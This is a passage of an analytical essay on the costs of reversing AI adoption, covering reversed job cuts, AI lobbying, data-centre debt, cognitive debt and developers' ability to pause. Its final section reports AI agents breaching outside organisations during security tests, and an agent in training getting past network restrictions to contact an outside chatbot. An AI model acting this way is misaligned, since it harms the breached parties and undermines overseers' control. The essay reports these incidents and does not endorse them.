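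Some companies have already reversed cuts of this kind. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system was answering calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had claimed its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said its focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for the work again.

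Neither reversal seems to have been very difficult, but both came early. The bank changed its mind within weeks, before the staff had found other jobs, and a customer-service agent takes far less time to train than a radiologist. Both companies also went on using AI. A better test would be an organisation that tried to rebuild a specialised department ten years after closing it, but AI systems of this kind have not existed long enough for that.

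### Users, companies and counties with something to lose

Users have already campaigned to keep a particular AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Some users objected because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and others because they regarded it as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. About 20,000 people signed a petition against this, but OpenAI went ahead.

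OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. These users had won a delay of about six months. Like the accountants who wanted their software back, they were defending something they had used for only a few years, so this kind of attachment can evidently form quickly. But their only power over OpenAI was to embarrass it or cancel their subscriptions, and they could switch to another model, as nearly everyone else had.

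The campaign also differs from the historical cases because the holder itself was withdrawing the service. If a government tried to ban companion chatbots, many of the same users would probably oppose the ban, this time with the AI companies on their side.

The companies have much more money than GPT-4o's admirers. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up political committees of its own. AI companies disagree about regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports more of it.

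These sums are large for American politics but small for the industry. Leading the Future's $125 million is less than 0.02 per cent of what the four largest investors planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. If new laws threatened those projects, the companies could afford to spend many times as much on politics.

So far the money has not obviously worked. The Democrats swept the midterm elections of November 2026, and Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* noted concerns that this would bring tougher AI regulation and slow the building of data centres. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that public worry about AI was a central issue in the campaign. Many things affect elections, and the committees may have swayed particular races. But AI companies can't restrict the vote the way Hawaii's constitution of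 1887 did in favour of the planters.

Local governments may be a more lasting constituency. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission studied five localities there and found that data centres supplied up to 31 per cent of local revenue. Loudoun County, the centre of the industry, taxes the computers inside the buildings, which has allowed it to tax homeowners less. If the data centres closed, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut spending on schools.

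Loudoun County would collect the same tax on computers that streamed films, so the revenue doesn't make it a defender of AI in particular. Despite that revenue, in March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centres in parts of the county and began to require their own approval for each one.

Texas, which offers data centres tax breaks, has gone further and paused approvals for connecting them to its grid. *KI-Anleihen* adds that stricter conditions in Texas, Georgia and Ohio could delay projects, and that these states account for more than half of the data centres planned in the United States. The pause costs the state fairly little, because it gives up only revenue it has never had, and no school has to dismiss a teacher. Closing data centres that already pay taxes would be much harder.

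In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for means to slow development. Their salaries, and in many cases their shares, depend on the industry, so under the condition g > a − s we would expect them to defend it. Perhaps they thought they would do nearly as well if development slowed, since skilled engineers can find other work and a slowdown that applied to every company would not ruin their own. Or they may have cared about something other than income. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though the Nawab's creditors probably would not have made even that one.

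### Who owes whom

In most of the historical cases where debt mattered, the grantor owed money to the holder or to people the holder protected. An AI user usually owes the supplier no more than the current bill. The large debts are the ones AI companies and data-centre builders owe their lenders.

These debts have grown quickly. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This borrowing made up about 31 per cent of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2026, compared with less than 6 per cent in 2023.

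Seven large technology companies also have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. These include leases that have not started yet, guarantees of chips' future value, and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige customers to pay for a service even if they don't use it. The Fed's total does not discount payments due in later years, so it is not directly comparable with debt. The Bank of England puts the exposure of the largest cloud companies at more than $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

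Estimates of the bonds alone also vary. Reuters counted $371 billion in bonds sold by five companies in 2026 up to early November, while Fitch counted about $277 billion. The two counts probably include different markets or types of bond.

The companies used to pay for most of their investment out of their own income. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report. A year earlier, they had a combined surplus of $36 billion. Microsoft still had a surplus of nearly $19 billion.

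A supplier's debt doesn't prevent a customer from leaving. If anything, it gives more bargaining power to a customer who can credibly threaten to leave, because the supplier needs the customer's fees to repay its lenders. Once the customer can no longer leave, the same debt gives the supplier a reason to raise the price.

The closest parallel to the Nawab is a small AI company that promises a fixed payment for computing while its income is uncertain. Its supplier may also have funded it. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports a speech in which Fed governor Michael Barr said that chip makers and large cloud companies had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. He called this "circular financing" because the start-ups use the money to buy or rent chips and computing from their investors.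 Such a company could easily lose its independence to its supplier. Its customers would owe nothing, but they might have to deal with a new owner.

### How the debts could affect everyone else

The debts could still make withdrawing from AI costly for people who never borrowed. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, names pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks as the holders. Lichtenberg reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. If a government restricted AI so tightly that these borrowers could not pay, part of the loss would fall on its own savers and pensioners.

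Shares may matter more than loans. American technology and AI companies make up between 16 and 26 per cent of the shares held by non-bank investors, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on a review by the European Central Bank. A pension fund with half its money in shares, and a fifth of that in these companies, would lose 5 per cent of its money if their share prices halved. That would be unpleasant, but pension funds have survived much larger losses in a single year.

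Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains that a sharp fall in AI shares could spread to the wider economy by reducing household consumption and business investment. Barr also warned that hedge funds that had invested borrowed money might have to sell other assets quickly, pushing down those prices too. In a survey by the New York Fed in September and October, 20 of 23 market participants named AI as a risk to the financial system. Barr was less concerned about direct losses, because the boom still relied on a limited amount of debt and the major banks had plenty of capital.

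The debts also last longer than much of the equipment they pay for. According to *KI-Anleihen*, about 61 per cent of the debt that the largest cloud companies issued in 2026 runs for more than seven years, and 28 per cent for more than 20. When chips wear out, their owner can decline to replace them but must still repay the debt. If it borrowed for 20 years, it may need the income from later generations of chips to pay for the first. Long debts therefore partly cancel the advantage of short-lived equipment.

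However, lenders can lose their money without anyone giving up the technology. The Fed compares investment in AI with the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s. When that boom ended, many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt. Other firms bought the cables cheaply, and people used the internet more than before. A financial crash could similarly make AI cheaper and more widely used, at least until the chips needed replacing.

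Economic growth could bind a government more tightly than the losses on any bond. Let b be the government's debt as a share of yearly output, r the interest rate, g the growth rate of output, and d the deficit before interest. The debt share then changes each year by roughly:

(r − g)b + d

Suppose a government's debt equals a year of national output, it pays 4 per cent interest, and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year in money terms. If it balances its budget before interest, its debt stays the same as a share of output. Now suppose AI raises growth to 5 per cent. The government can then run a deficit before interest of 1 per cent of output every year without raising that share, and it will probably spend the money on something voters want to keep. If it later gives up AI and growth returns to 4 per cent, it has to raise taxes or cut spending by 1 per cent of output to keep the share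 stable. It would also lose revenue if output fell during the changeover. All this would be true even if the government owed the AI companies nothing.

AI's contribution to growth is uncertain. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4 per cent of the economy. He cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more. This growth came largely from building data centres, and it will fade when construction slows, whether or not anyone gives up AI. Growth that comes from using AI would make it hard for a government to give the technology up, but that growth is much harder to measure.

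Governments might also take on the debts themselves. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026), an opinion piece, predicts that the US government will end up bearing the risk of the loans that financed AI data centres. Fannie Mae is the mortgage company that the government rescued in 2008. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for the borrowing, but she soon withdrew the remark, and a White House adviser ruled out a bailout. If the government did guarantee the loans, it would be regulating an industry whose failure it would have to pay for. The AI case would then look much more like the historical ones, because the grantor would be liable to the holder's lenders.

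### Debts that nobody can collect

Programmers speak of "technical debt" when a shortcut in writing software makes the software harder to maintain later. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adapted the term to "cognitive debt" after recording the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and they had more trouble quoting from what they had just written.

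The comparison with debt is useful because these costs can grow while nobody deals with them. A programmer who builds new features on badly written code will have more to rewrite later. But technical debt has no creditor, so when a company in a sense defaults by scrapping its bad code, nobody can seize its property or collect its revenue.

The company still has to write new software, which belongs under sunk infrastructure, and it may have nobody who understands the old software, which belongs under lost skills. Cognitive debt, if Kosmyna and colleagues are right about it, is another name for skill that people have lost or never formed. Adding these to the reversal cost as separate debts would count the same losses twice.

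A supplier may still profit from such costs. If its AI system wrote a company's software and no one else can maintain it, the supplier can charge more for maintenance. The supplier would lose this power if the customer found an alternative, whereas a creditor keeps its claim even when the borrower no longer needs the creditor.

### Whether developers can still stop

Events in 2026 partly tested whether AI developers can stop. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during its own tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

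On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

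So developers could stop, and the losses outsiders could see were modest. Between July and October the four largest investors hardly changed their spending plans for the year, by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but that was because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. In mid-November Anthropic was about to go public. None of this measures what OpenAI lost, which would include weeks of work and whatever GPT-6.1 Astra might have earned.

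These were also the easiest kinds of stop to make. A pause in training leaves existing models in place, and the developer may be able to use the idle chips to serve customers. No customer depends on a model that was never released. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms rely on would be much more expensive, because the developer would lose the fees that pay for its computing.

Take-or-pay contracts and leases affect this in a slightly unexpected way. The developer owes the payments whether it stops or not, so they don't add to the cost of stopping while it has the money. They limit how long it can afford to stop. Let C be its cash reserves, F its fixed monthly payments, R its normal monthly income after running costs, and s the share of that income it loses by stopping. If its remaining income doesn't cover the payments, it can hold out for this many months:

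C / (F − (1 − s)R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has reserves of 30, fixed payments of 10 a month and a normal income of 12 a month. If it pauses training and loses no income, it can continue the pause indefinitely. If it loses a quarter of its income, it can last 30 months, and if it loses half, seven and a half months. If it withdraws its models completely and so loses all its income, it can last three months.

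More borrowing shortens these times. If the fixed payments rise from 10 to 12, a developer that loses a quarter of its income can last 10 months instead of 30. Some AI companies already face higher borrowing costs. Reuters reported that the annual price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record in October 2026, at more than 3 per cent of the debt. Barr said that the weaker firms, which depend on outside money, had seen their costs rise significantly. These firms would probably be the first that could not afford a long pause.

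The share s also depends on what other developers do. A company that pauses alone may keep its customers for a few weeks, but it will lose more of them as its rivals release better models. If all the developers paused together, customers would have no better models to switch to, and most of that loss would disappear. Each developer would then depend less on its reserves, although lenders who had financed data centres for the next generation of models might wait longer to be repaid.
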